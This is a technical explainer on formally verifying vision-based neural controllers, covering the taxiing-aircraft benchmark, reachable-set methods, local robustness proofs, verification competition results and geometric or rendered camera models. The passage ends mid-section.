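# Formal verification of camera and lidar perception in learned control loops

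## What does it mean to prove a camera-driven vehicle safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. Control engineers have decades of experience applying it to machines with hand-written software. Many newer vehicles and aircraft steer at least partly by neural networks, which are functions whose numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, are fitted to examples by a computer. The network's input is a camera image or a lidar scan, which is a set of distances measured with laser pulses. Lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control already work roughly like this.

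Engineers usually gain confidence in a camera-driven vehicle by running it many times, on the road or in a simulator. A proof also covers the runs that nobody has tried. It requires a mathematical model of the whole vehicle, including how the camera turns a scene into an image, and most of the difficulty is in modeling that step.

### One turn of the loop

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide a camera-driven vehicle into four parts. The sensor takes a picture. The perception module, which is the learned component, uses the picture to estimate the vehicle's state. The state is a few physical quantities, such as position, heading and speed. The controller turns the estimate into a command, such as a steering angle. The dynamics are the equations that give the next state from the current state and the command.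 The sensor then takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command affects the next picture.

One turn of the loop fits on a line:

next state = f(s, C(P(s, e)))

The letter s stands for the true state, also called the ground truth, and e for the environment, which includes light, weather, tyre marks on the tarmac and anything else that affects the picture. P(s, e) is the estimate that results when the camera takes its picture at state s in environment e, so P covers both the camera and the network behind it. C is the controller and f the dynamics. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses the same equation but has P stand for the camera alone and includes the image-reading network in C, which doesn't change the mathematics. The environment can change from one step of the control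 loop to the next, so a proof has to hold for every sequence of environments, not just for one fixed environment.

Some vehicles use an end-to-end controller, a single network that maps the picture straight to a command without first estimating the vehicle's position. This matters for proofs because people can measure the error in an estimated position and try to bound it, whereas a steering command has no true value to compare it with and can be judged only by its consequences. A system that estimates position can sometimes be turned into an end-to-end controller, though. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a network to estimate an aircraft's position and heading. The network's last layer and their steering rule were both linear, so they merged the two into one network that maps the picture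 to a rudder command.

### An aircraft that taxis by a wing camera

That aircraft has become the standard small example in this field. It is based on Boeing's TaxiNet, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes as a network that takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and sends its output to a handwritten controller. Julian and colleagues built their version in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, where a Cessna 208B taxis at 5 m/s along a runway at Grant County International Airport and the camera provides one image per second.

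Each picture starts as 200 × 360 colour pixels, which is 216,000 numbers. Julian and colleagues crop away the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to grey, cut it into 128 square blocks and average the 16 brightest pixels in each. These averages form an image of 8 × 16 pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) kept these images and turned the example into a verification problem that several later groups have reused.

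Two numbers describe the state. The crosstrack position p is the distance in metres from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other. The heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centre line. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, give the dynamics as

rate of change of p = v sin θ

rate of change of θ = (v / L) tan φ

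where v is the speed of 5 m/s, L the wheelbase of 5 m and φ the steering angle. The steering law is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with the network's estimates standing in for p and θ. The runway's edges lie at p = ±10 m.

In the steering law, the heading error θ and the steering angle φ must both be in degrees. For an aircraft 5 m off centre and pointing straight ahead, the law gives φ = −3.7, which is a gentle correction in degrees but more than half a turn of the nosewheel in radians. Both angles must then be converted to radians for the rest of the arithmetic. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses the same gains and gives the heading error in degrees. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) labels the heading error in radians but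 states its starting range in degrees, which would mislead anyone who copied the formulas as written.

We can then compute a few seconds of taxiing on a pocket calculator. Cai and colleagues advance the equations in steps of 0.05 s and hold the steering angle fixed for a full second, so the angle chosen from each picture applies for twenty steps. We assume for now that the network's estimates are perfect.

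| Time | p | θ | φ for the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 0.0° | −3.70° |
| 1 s | 4.85 m | −3.7° | −1.96° |
| 2 s | 4.44 m | −5.7° | −0.80° |

During the first second the aircraft mostly turns and hardly moves sideways. By the second picture it points towards the centre line, and the heading term in the control law (+1.63°) cancels almost half of the position term (−3.59°), which keeps the aircraft from swinging across the line. By the same calculation, the aircraft is within ten centimetres of the centre line after twenty seconds.

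### Safe from which starts?

A safety property specifies a set of bad states. The vehicle is safe if no run from an allowed starting state enters that set, whatever sequence of environments the vehicle meets. For the taxiing aircraft, the bad set is usually every state with p beyond ±10 m, but other choices are reasonable. Boeing's own requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line, and *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds that the heading must never exceed 35°, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre from there. A proof for the 10 m limit does not establish either of these requirements. Mitra and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of property for the same aircraft, which involves computing the probability that it eventually leaves the taxiway rather than requiring that it never does.

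The allowed starting states matter just as much. Akinwande and colleagues allow p within 10 m and θ within 10°, which includes an aircraft 10 cm inside the runway edge with its nose pointing 10° outward. It drifts sideways at 0.87 m/s and leaves the runway in less than a fifth of a second, before the steering has turned it by more than a degree or two. The camera doesn't cause this failure. Because the system isn't safe from every start in this range, a map showing which starts are safe is more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

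Unlike testing, a proof must cover every case. Julian and colleagues first ran 400 ordinary simulations, with an earlier steering rule, under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than 1.015 m from the centre line. They then searched for failures, letting each pixel change by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a sequence of 26 slightly altered images that caused the aircraft to leave the taxiway. With a limit of 0.027 the search found no failure, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

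### Reachable sets, boxes and cells

Because there are infinitely many possible runs, a proof must use sets of states rather than check each run separately. On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and θ on the vertical axis, the bad states form a strip down each side. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any allowed start. If the reachable set never touches either strip as the aircraft moves, the aircraft is safe.

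Computing the exact shape of the ink is usually infeasible. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that continuous motion alone can make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance of it. Analysts can instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler shape that surely contains all the ink and perhaps some clean paper too. If this larger shape misses the strips, so does the ink. Such an analysis is sound, which means that any system it proves safe is safe in the model analysed. But it can raise false alarms, because when the larger shape touches a strip, the aircraft may be unsafe or the shape may just be too big, and the analysis alone cannot show which.

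The taxiing aircraft shows how unreachable states get into the computed set. Suppose the aircraft again starts at p = 5 m and θ = 0°, but the network can misjudge the position by up to 1 m and the heading by up to 2° (invented figures, for illustration). The steering angle then lies between −5.32° and −2.08°. One second later, p lies between 4.78 m and 4.91 m, and θ between −5.3° and −2.1°. These ranges form a rectangle, but the true reachable set is a thin line between two of its opposite corners, because the steering angle determines both values, and harder steering gives a smaller p together with a more negative θ. The rectangle includes the state p = 4.78 m with θ = −2.1°, for example, but no steering angle leads to it.

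Many methods then round outward a second time by laying a grid over the sheet and treating each cell as a unit. ArjomandBigdeli et al. and Cai et al. both use 128 × 128 cells. On the sheet that Cai et al. analyse, with p from −11 to 11 m and θ from −30° to 30°, each cell is about 17 cm wide and half a degree tall. The thin line above passes through 9 cells, but the rectangle touches 16. A method that works with rectangles has to mark all 16 as reachable and start the next second from every point in them, so the surplus grows from step to step.

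Cells make the problem finite. For each cell, the analysis computes once which cells can come next and draws arrows to them. Following the arrows forward from the allowed starts gives an over-approximation of everything reachable. Following them backward from the shaded strips finds every cell that might lead into those strips, and all the other cells are safe starts. This gives the map we were looking for in the previous section.

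Sometimes the forward search runs into a patch of cells whose arrows all lead back into the patch. Such a patch is an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside it. An invariant that stays clear of the strips settles the matter for all time, where a plain forward calculation covers only as many seconds as the computer has worked through. (The states between two steering updates need checking as well, since an aircraft could leave the runway between one picture and the next.)

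The arrows also depend on a guaranteed range for the steering angle over a whole cell, which a network verifier computes. The verifier starts with a box of inputs, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input. It carries these limits through the network layer by layer, rounding outward wherever a layer is not linear, until it has limits that enclose every possible output. If those limits are too loose to settle the question, it halves the box or treats a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, then bounds each piece again.

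Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these two steps. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which shows how seriously the field takes soundness. However, many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. The organisers had to fix one software version to judge borderline cases, and they concede that no verdict on such cases is independent of the implementation. Rounding hardly matters when the vehicle has metres of runway to spare, but a soundness proof always applies to a model of the system, including the arithmetic that model assumes.

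### What a camera adds

Suppose the aircraft had a perfect position sensor, so that the controller received p and θ directly. Akinwande and colleagues treat this as the special case in which the sensor passes the state through unchanged. The environment e then drops out of the loop equation. The verifier's input box is the cell itself, with a lower and an upper limit for each of p and θ, and everything above works as described.

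Proving closed-loop safety is now fairly routine for small networks. Mitra and colleagues cite a dozen works that do so from a few noise-free sensor readings. Cai and colleagues note that the networks in a 2023 competition for such systems generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett wrote in *Closing the Loop* that scalability was still the central obstacle, because existing solvers could not handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications.

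Chakraborty and Bansal computed the unsafe starting states for the taxiing aircraft twice, once with perfect estimates and once with estimates from a network reading simulated camera images. With the network, all the original unsafe states remained unsafe and more were added, especially near the runway's edges. When the aircraft is near an edge and pointing away from the centre line, little of the runway is in view and the network's estimates are badly wrong. The calculation interpolates between images taken at grid points, so it finds failures but doesn't prove that the remaining starting states are safe.

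To turn that chart into a proof, a verifier would again need an input box, which can be a range of values for each pixel. With a box around a single picture, it can prove local robustness, the property that small pixel changes do not change the network's output much. But as Julian and colleagues point out, that leaves open what happens over many steps of the loop. A proof about the loop would need the set of all pictures the camera could deliver from anywhere in a cell, in any permitted light and weather, and nobody has a formula for that set.

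## Why can't the set of valid images be written down?

In one sense the set is easy to name. Let I(s, e) be the picture that the camera takes at state s in environment e. The pictures possible from one cell are then

{ I(s, e) : s in the cell, e in the operational design domain }

where the operational design domain is the stated range of light, weather and places in which the vehicle has to work. A verifier can do nothing with this line as it stands. It needs a formula for I and explicit limits on e, and engineers have neither for a real camera on a real road. Even with both in hand, they would face a set that lies in a space with one dimension per pixel value.

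### No definition in pixels

Every query to a neural network verifier has two parts. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls them the input specification, a condition that selects the inputs to check, and the output specification, a condition on the results. The verifier has to determine whether every input that meets the first condition produces a result that meets the second.

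For an aircraft with a perfect position sensor, the input specification is the four numbers that bound a cell. For a car that brakes by camera, the specification might be "every image with a car 5 metres ahead", which has no definition in terms of pixels. The car ahead may be white or black, clean or muddy, a van or a convertible, and no single pixel has to take any particular value. A program that could correctly decide whether any image shows a car 5 metres ahead would itself be a perfect perception system, and could replace the network.

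Ordinary software has this problem less often. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that programs come with natural requirements, such as terminating or never deadlocking, whereas it can be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. Mitra and colleagues give the example of lane markings. Nobody can realistically define them by the colour density of pixels, but it is easy to say that the estimated distance from the lane's centre should be close to the true distance. However, the true distance is not one of the network's inputs, so a tool that examines only the network has nothing to compare the estimate with.

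Without an input specification, every pixel can take any value. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that the verifier then always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because the images, some of which have no texture at all, are too unlike anything a road camera produces.

### Two numbers against 128

Even if someone supplied limits for every pixel, splitting the input box into smaller boxes would take too much computation. Halving both state ranges of the taxiing aircraft seven times gives the grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. Halving each of the 128 pixel ranges just once gives 2^128 boxes, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that checked a billion boxes a second would need some 10^22 years to check them all. The 128-pixel image is already a drastically shrunken version of the original colour picture,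 which contains 216,000 numbers. Halving the range of each of those once would give a number of boxes about 65,000 digits long.

These figures describe one crude method, and nobody has proved that every method must take exponential time. Real verifiers split only where they must, and often on the network's internal units instead of its input pixels. Still, there is some reason to expect the worst case to be hard. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester translated 3-SAT logic puzzles into small networks, so that verifying the network also solves the puzzle. A verifier whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle within a similar limit, and nobody has found a method that does this. Specific puzzles can still be easy, and four of the competing tools solved all 100 of Manino's.

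### One place, many pictures

An aircraft's camera can produce different images at the same p and θ, depending on the time of day, whether the tarmac is wet, whether the lens is dirty, and whether a fuel truck is in view. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues write that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of real images a system might encounter.

This variation also affects how accurately a network classifies images. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained networks to recognise German traffic signs, then tested them on Belgian and Chinese photographs of the sign types that the countries share. Ladner and colleagues report that one network classified 96% of the German photographs correctly, 88% of the Belgian ones and 82% of the Chinese ones.

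A box of pixel ranges is also a poor way to represent the set of valid images. Suppose two photographs of the same stretch of runway, one taken in sun and one under cloud, differ in all 128 pixels. The smallest box that contains both has 2^128 corners. Two of those corners are the photographs, and the rest mix pixels from both. Hardly any of these mixtures could come from a camera. A network that steers well on every real image may steer badly on a mixture, and then no verifier can prove that it steers well on the whole box.

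### Proofs about a single picture

Verifiers do much better when they start from a picture that somebody has actually taken. Call it x⁰, and let N be the network. N is locally robust at x⁰ with radius ε if

|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i implies that N(x) = N(x⁰)

where N(x) is the class that the network reports, such as "stop sign". For a network that reports a number, like a distance, exact equality is too much to ask, and the requirement becomes |N(x) − N(x⁰)| ≤ δ for some tolerance δ. Either way the input specification is now an ordinary box with explicit limits. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that research on verifying learned models has concentrated on this property, and traces the emphasis to high-dimensional inputs such as images.

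The radius is usually tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses ε = 1/255, which lets each colour value rise or fall by one level on a scale of 0 to 255. Each proof covers only the small box of images within that radius, so even after a thousand proofs, the next picture from the road will almost surely lie outside every box.

A cloud that darkens the runway by ten levels takes the image outside the box, because every pixel moves ten times further than the box allows. A slight movement of the camera can carry the edge of a painted line across a pixel, which then jumps from white to grey while its neighbours stay the same. MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor scenes, sets the box to the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes while the camera moves a little. The movements are on the order of 0.00025 degrees, or 0.01 mm, which an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers in two microseconds.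 For movements this small, the best tools in Ladner and colleagues' results proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six.

Local robustness also checks only whether the network's output stays the same, not whether it is correct. A network that reports "on the centre line" for every picture is perfectly robust at every radius, even though it would let the aircraft roll off the runway. On a labelled test picture, researchers can require the true label instead of N(x⁰), then count how many pictures the network classifies correctly and how many it provably classifies correctly throughout the box. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University did this with networks trained to make such proofs possible, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. At a radius of 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly and 66.0% provably so throughout the box. The same design trained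 for a radius of 8/255 achieved 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for larger boxes made the classifier less accurate, and each label still applies only to the box around its own picture.

### Which networks are within reach?

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties the organisers posed about VGG16, including some that let every pixel vary and some that let only one vary.

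Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to relate each patch to the others, were much harder to verify. The two in the competition were very small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 robustness properties in the 100 seconds allowed for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but that result deserves some suspicion because ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The designers of this benchmark had also removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a tool that declared everything robust would rarely be proved wrong.

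The object detection test used a cut-down version of YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects. The network reads 52 × 52 pixel images, and the requirement was lenient, in that at least one predicted box must still locate the object. α,β-CROWN proved that this held in 66 of 72 cases.

On four benchmarks, no tool proved any property. One has 45 traffic-sign problems that allow pixel values to change by 1 to 15 levels, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. Another, the Collins Aerospace benchmark, has an input of 1.2 million values, and four tools found counterexamples to all six of its problems. The properties with counterexamples were false, so a better verifier could not have proved them, although a better network might satisfy them.

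Verifiers can run out of time even on networks built to be verified. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about the specially trained classifiers, and it left 2,994 unanswered, including 14% of those about one wide network. Verifiers are improving, and people can now build them quickly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced one in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second in the competition with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. But Mitra and colleagues judged in 2025 that formal verification was out of reach for most realistic, state-of-the-art perception because the networks have billions of parameters, and no network in the 2026 results comes near that size.

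### Twenty-three points on a parked aeroplane

Some recent work verifies more than an unchanged label. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that helps estimate a camera's position relative to a parked aeroplane. The network detects 23 keypoints, which are fixed spots on the aircraft's surface. For each one it produces a heatmap, a grid of scores that is highest where the keypoint seems to be. A separate geometric calculation then finds the position and orientation that best fit all 23 points. The network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and its input is a 64 × 64 pixel colour image, or 12,288 numbers.

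The output specification is based on how much pose error the task can tolerate. At the loosest setting, the orientation may be wrong by 10° about each axis and the position by 4 m, 4 m and 20 m along the three axes. Luo and Liu use a linear approximation to convert these tolerances into joint limits on the keypoint errors. Earlier work limited each keypoint separately. Separate limits are stricter than necessary because errors in different keypoints can cancel, but the limits have to be safe even when all the errors add up. In a small example with two keypoints, and so four error coordinates, the joint limit requires the four errors to sum to something between −1 and 1. With separate limits, one coordinate can be off by a pixel, but the other three can have no error.

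To check the joint rule, the method first computes an over-approximation of all the heatmaps the network could produce. It then searches that set for heatmaps whose peaks break the rule. If none exist, the network is robust for every input in the specified input set. If the search finds any, the result is only "unknown", because an over-approximation can include heatmaps the network can't produce.

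The input set is more elaborate than a box and consists of a real photograph, up to four altered copies with a person or vehicle pasted in, and every blend of these pictures. The table gives results for copies in which the pasted object covers part of the aeroplane, and for changes of brightness. A tolerance of 1 is the loosest setting, and 0.1 allows errors a tenth as large. "Passed testing" means that all 100 random samples from the input set met the requirement.

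| Change to the picture | Tolerance | Passed testing | Proved, joint limits | Proved, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object over the aeroplane | 1 | 196 of 196 | 187 | 98 |
| Four copies, each with an object over the aeroplane | 1 | 126 of 126 | 65 | 39 |
| Brightness up or down by 2 levels | 1 | 200 of 200 | 198 | 109 |
| Brightness up or down by 2 levels | 0.5 | 198 of 198 | 198 | 0 |
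| Brightness up or down by 2 levels | 0.1 | 86 of 97 | 7 | 0 |

The joint limits clearly help. At half the loosest tolerance, the method proves every case with them and none without them. The result in the last row is weaker, with 86 pictures passing testing but only seven covered by the proof. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to their over-approximation. The row also starts from 97 pictures instead of 200 because they counted only photographs on which the network was accurate enough before any alteration, and at the strictest tolerance it was not accurate enough on more than half.

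The changes are still small. A shift of two brightness levels out of 255 is less than a passing cloud causes, and each such proof took about a minute on a server with eight graphics processors. The blends are also odd pictures, because a photograph halfway between one with a mechanic and one without shows a half-transparent mechanic. The set does not include a picture of the mechanic standing one metre further to the left unless somebody has pasted that one in too.

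### Training a network to recognise the condition

All the proofs so far start from particular photographs. Cheng and colleagues tried to prove something closer to a real safety requirement, for a network that Audi had developed as a running backup for its driving system. This direct perception network turns a camera image straight into a few quantities that a controller can use, in this case the next point to drive to and the car's orientation there. The requirement was roughly that, for every image in which the road bends strongly to the right, the network's output would never steer the car strongly to the left.

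Since nobody can define "bends strongly to the right" in pixels, a second, smaller network, called an input property characterizer, was trained to recognise it from images that people had labelled. The characterizer takes its input from one of the last layers of Audi's network, where the image has been reduced to a short list of abstract features, instead of from the image itself. The verifier then checks whether any combination of values in that layer makes the characterizer report a right-hand bend while the remaining layers steer left.

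This approach avoids two obstacles. Human labels replace a definition, and only the last few layers of the network need analysis, so the calculation doesn't include the pixels.

The verifier still needs to know which values those units can take. Sound bounds would have to cover all conceivable images, which would bring back the textureless counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded each unit's range over the training data, which came from one segment of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. Ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded how much neighbouring units differed. In operation, a monitor checks every new image and raises a warning if its values fall outside the recorded region. If there is no warning, the image's values lie within the region that the proof covers.

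With this set-up they proved, conditionally, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight there, which is a much more likely mistake, and they suspected that the network itself was the cause.

The proof also depends on the characterizer. If an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it, the proof doesn't cover that image, so the network could produce any output for it. Cheng and colleagues first assume that a characterizer with no errors on its training images makes none on other images. They acknowledge that this may fail, and offer a weaker result for that case, in which the guarantee holds only with a probability that depends on how often such misses occur. The proof about the last layers then depends on a statistical estimate of the characterizer's miss rate, which someone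 has to obtain by testing.

The approach failed for some conditions. For traffic in neighbouring lanes, the trained characterizer did little better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a network's last layers discard information that doesn't affect its output. If Audi's network didn't use information about a car in the next lane, those layers would retain none for the characterizer to detect. This is a problem because a safety engineer may care most about the things the network ignores.

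*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that a related method, which puts a trained image generator into the specification, has the same weakness, because its guarantee is only as good as the generator. For a simple enough scene, such as white lines on flat tarmac, the geometry of the camera can provide a specification with no trained part.

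## Can geometry predict what the camera will see?

Geometry can predict what an ideal camera will see if the scene is fully described. The standard model is the pinhole camera, a dark box with a tiny hole in place of a lens. Light from each point of the scene passes through the hole in a straight line and lands on one spot of the sensor. A short formula gives the position of that spot.

### One corner of a runway

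Measure everything from the hole, with X to the right, Y downwards and Z straight ahead. A point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at

column u = u₀ + f · X / Z

row v = v₀ + f · Y / Z

where (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the sensor, counted in pixel widths. Dividing by Z makes distant things small. Rounding u and v down to whole numbers gives the pixel.

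Take a camera with 640 × 480 pixels, each 15 micrometres wide, and a focal length of 8 mm, so that f = 8 / 0.015 = 533 pixels. An aircraft is approaching a runway 40 m wide. It is on the centre line, 100 m up and 1,000 m short of the runway, with the camera level. The near right-hand corner is then at X = 20, Y = 100 and Z = 1,000, and it appears at

u = 320 + 533 × 20 / 1,000 = 330.7

v = 240 + 533 × 100 / 1,000 = 293.3

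which is the pixel in column 330 and row 293. If the aircraft is off to one side or has its nose down, we first shift and rotate the corner's coordinates to match. This is how the state enters the formula.

If we know only that the aircraft is between 900 and 1,000 m away and between 95 and 105 m up, then u lies between 330.7 and 331.9 and v between 290.7 and 302.2, so the corner falls somewhere in a patch 2 pixels wide and 13 high. The other corners have their own patches, but the same distance and height determine where every corner falls, so most combinations of pixels from the different patches never occur in one picture.

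Rounding also makes many positions produce the same image. At a height of 100 m, this corner stays in the same pixel while the aircraft is anywhere from 988 to 1,006 m away. So a continuous range of positions produces only finitely many images, though possibly very many.

### A camera made of network units

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) rewrote the camera as a neural network with hand-set weights and joined it to the controller. An ordinary verifier can then analyse the pair as one network that takes a few numbers as input instead of an image.

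In the example, an aircraft flies straight towards a runway at 25 m/s, so distance, height and pitch describe its state. The camera produces a 16 × 16 black-and-white image, in which a pixel lights up if one of the runway's two long edges passes through it. An end-to-end controller with two layers of 128 units, trained to imitate example landings, sets how fast the nose moves up or down.

The division by Z is difficult because it gives a curve, and these networks are built from ReLUs, units that compute max(x, 0), which can only produce functions made of flat pieces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway edge fall in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), instead of by its position. This moves the division outside the network. The conversion is reversible, so a proof in the new coordinates also holds in the old ones.

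The network must then decide, for each pixel, whether a line crosses one of the pixel's four sides. The textbook test compares the signs of four expressions, which are all linear once the network receives ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃ as an extra input. ReLUs can compare signs exactly, because a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The test takes 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 units per edge for this tiny image. A 640 × 480 image would need about 21 million units per edge.

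Santa Cruz and Shoukry first divided the new coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cells and looked for a tolerance, meaning how far the commands within a cell could differ from the command at its centre before the aircraft might reach an unsafe state. Each trial value of the tolerance took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds to check. A verifier then confirmed that the joined network stays within the tolerance, taking an average of 76 seconds per cell. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report times for up to 500 cells, and at that rate all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

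The proof shows that the controller meets its safety requirement, but the requirement was undemanding. The only unsafe state was a single configuration, 200 m up with a pitch of 1 radian, and the search covered only 20 steps, which is two seconds or 50 m of flight. The tolerance was 1.1 radians per second, so the pitch rate could be wrong by 63° per second without violating the requirement. The proof does not cover touching down on the runway. The main contribution is an image model that is exact for the ideal camera and has no learned part.

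### Places that share a picture

A different approach uses the rounding. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Habeeb, Deka and colleagues described a scene as a list of coloured triangles, as computer-graphics software does. To draw a picture, their program discards triangles that are out of view, trims those partly in view, projects the corners with the pinhole formula and fills in the pixels between them. Where triangles overlap, the nearest one determines the colour.

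Around any camera position there is a region from which the camera takes exactly the same picture, which Habeeb and colleagues call an image-invariant region. The same picture always produces the same command, so they run the network only once per region and don't have to analyse the network's internals. This avoids the problem of verifying large networks. The region then moves as a block. The program checks whether it has swept through a triangle, cuts the region into new invariant regions and repeats the process until every piece has reached the target or hit something.

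The number of regions limits the method, because every corner in the scene adds borders where the picture changes. The basic algorithm handled scenes of about 100 triangles. Mitra and colleagues report that the largest scenes had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. The vehicle, a simulated drone that follows a road, is also simplified to a single point that always moves forward, with a camera that always faces the same way.

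The follow-up, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, uses interval images instead of exact ones for speed. An interval image gives the lowest and highest red, green and blue values that each pixel can take when the camera is anywhere in a region. This is a box of pixel ranges like those used for local robustness, except that its limits come from the scene instead of a chosen radius.

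A network verifier works out which commands the network could choose for that box, say "left" and "straight". The program moves one copy of the region for each command, forming a tree of branches. If a branch hits a triangle, the collision may be a false alarm, because the box also contains mixtures of pixels that the camera can't produce. The program then traces the collision back to the part of the starting region that could lead to it and computes a tighter interval image for that part. If the network can't choose the branch's commands from there, the program drops the branch. If the answer is still unclear, it splits the part and tries again.

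This method handles scenes with tens of thousands of edges, but each interval image can still be slow to compute. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) timed the method on 49 × 49 pixel images with camera movements of 1 to 3 cm. Each interval image took two to four minutes for one scene and 26 to 29 minutes for another.

### Scenes fitted to photographs

Someone has to draw those triangles, so Li and colleagues instead use a Gaussian splat, a kind of scene that a computer can build from photographs. It consists of up to hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a fitting program adjusts until pictures of them match the photographs.

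To draw a pixel, the renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, works out how opaque it is at that pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. If blob i has colour cᵢ and opacity aᵢ at the pixel, then

pixel colour = sum over i of cᵢ · aᵢ · (product of 1 − aⱼ over every blob j in front of i)

Abstract rendering carries out the same steps for a range of camera positions and angles instead of a single one, and keeps a lower and an upper limit on every quantity. These limits hold for every position and angle in the range, so the method is sound for the splat scene.

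Two of the steps needed new mathematics. Finding a blob's opacity requires inverting a matrix, and ordinary bounds on an inverse become enormous when the blob is long and thin. Li and colleagues replace the inverse with a series of additions and multiplications, plus a bound on what the series leaves out. Blending normally starts by sorting the blobs by distance. When the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs might be in front, and adding up all the possible orders can turn a pixel white when no camera would record it as white. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs, as in the formula above. In an example with three blobs, the upper limit on a pixel's red value was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison. The highest value found by random sampling was 0.574.

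Full scenes give much looser limits. The gap in the table is the distance between a pixel's lower and upper colour limits, averaged over the image. A gap of 1.73 would mean every pixel could be anything from black to white. The sampled gap comes from random camera poses, so it may be slightly too small.

| Scene | Camera movement | Image size | Time | Gap, computed | Gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
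| Lego bulldozer | 10 cm | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Simulated airport | 50 cm | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Simulated airport | turn of 0.001 radians | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

At the airport, the computed pixel range for a 50 cm movement is nine times as wide as the sampled one. If a controller were analyzed with ranges this wide, it might appear able to issue almost any command. Li and colleagues haven't tried this, and leave the closed loop to future work. At 20 minutes per cell, the 16,384 cells of the taxiing example would take about seven and a half months on the same hardware. Each of those cells also spans half a degree of heading, several times the turn in the last row.

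Still, the method is 2 to 14 times faster than interval images in the paper's comparison and, unlike interval images, allows the camera to turn.

### Moving parts

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) do verify the full control loop, but with much simpler images. They test three standard simulated systems: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, and a two-link arm called Acrobot.

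They treat a picture as a stack of cut-outs. In Acrobot, the upper arm turns about a fixed point, while the lower arm turns about its own joint and is also carried along by the end of the upper arm. Each cut-out has a mask α, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 where it doesn't. With the second part in front,

pixel = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) · background + α₁(1 − α₂) · colour₁ + α₂ · colour₂

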